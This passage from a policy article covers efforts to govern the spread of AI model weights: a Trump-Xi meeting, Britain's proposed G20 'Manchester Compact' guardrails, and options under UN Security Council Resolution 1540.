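The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, which does not address who may obtain a model.

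Trump's position makes a binding global licensing rule unlikely for now, even though his government briefly imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic in June. He might find a ban on theft easier to accept, since it would protect American developers without restricting what they may release.

Britain's proposal is broader. It takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the group to agree on a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

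- People can make AI do what they want, notice when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and "kept out of the hands of bad actors".

The last of these comes closest to non-proliferation, but the Prime Minister's Office does not explain how governments would achieve it and does not mention weights. The AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Rules on how developers protect their weights would fit in those standards.

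The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, but not Malaysia, Singapore or the United Arab Emirates, whose ports smugglers have relied on heavily. Its agreements are also political promises, so a Manchester Compact would probably resemble the PSI more than Resolution 1540. Willing governments would act first, and the others would have no legal duty to follow.

On 31 December 2025, the last day of Slovenia's Security Council term, Slovenia and fellow members France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement on AI and international security. They promised to keep following AI's implications for the Council's work but took no position on how to govern AI. Stimson attributes this caution to divisions among UN members over whether the Council should have any role. Denmark and Greece leave the Council at the end of 2026. The General Assembly has set up a scientific panel and a Global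 Dialogue on AI Governance, where every country has a voice, but it cannot impose laws on its members as the Council did in 2004.

UN work on AI and Resolution 1540 has so far been mostly educational. In May 2026 UNODA launched an updated online course on the resolution with more material on science and technology. In June its staff joined a University of Warwick symposium on how AI, electronic transfers and services sold online affect proliferation risk. Contributors are preparing articles on these subjects. UNODA has also proposed an AI tool for recognising controlled goods, which would help officials enforce existing rules but would not control AI models.

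A more formal option is to use the review of Resolution 1540 due by December 2027. The 1540 Committee could encourage states to report how they control electronic transfers of technology, which would cover model weights in any country that includes them on its export control list. This would not require a new resolution, but any of the Committee's 15 members could block it.
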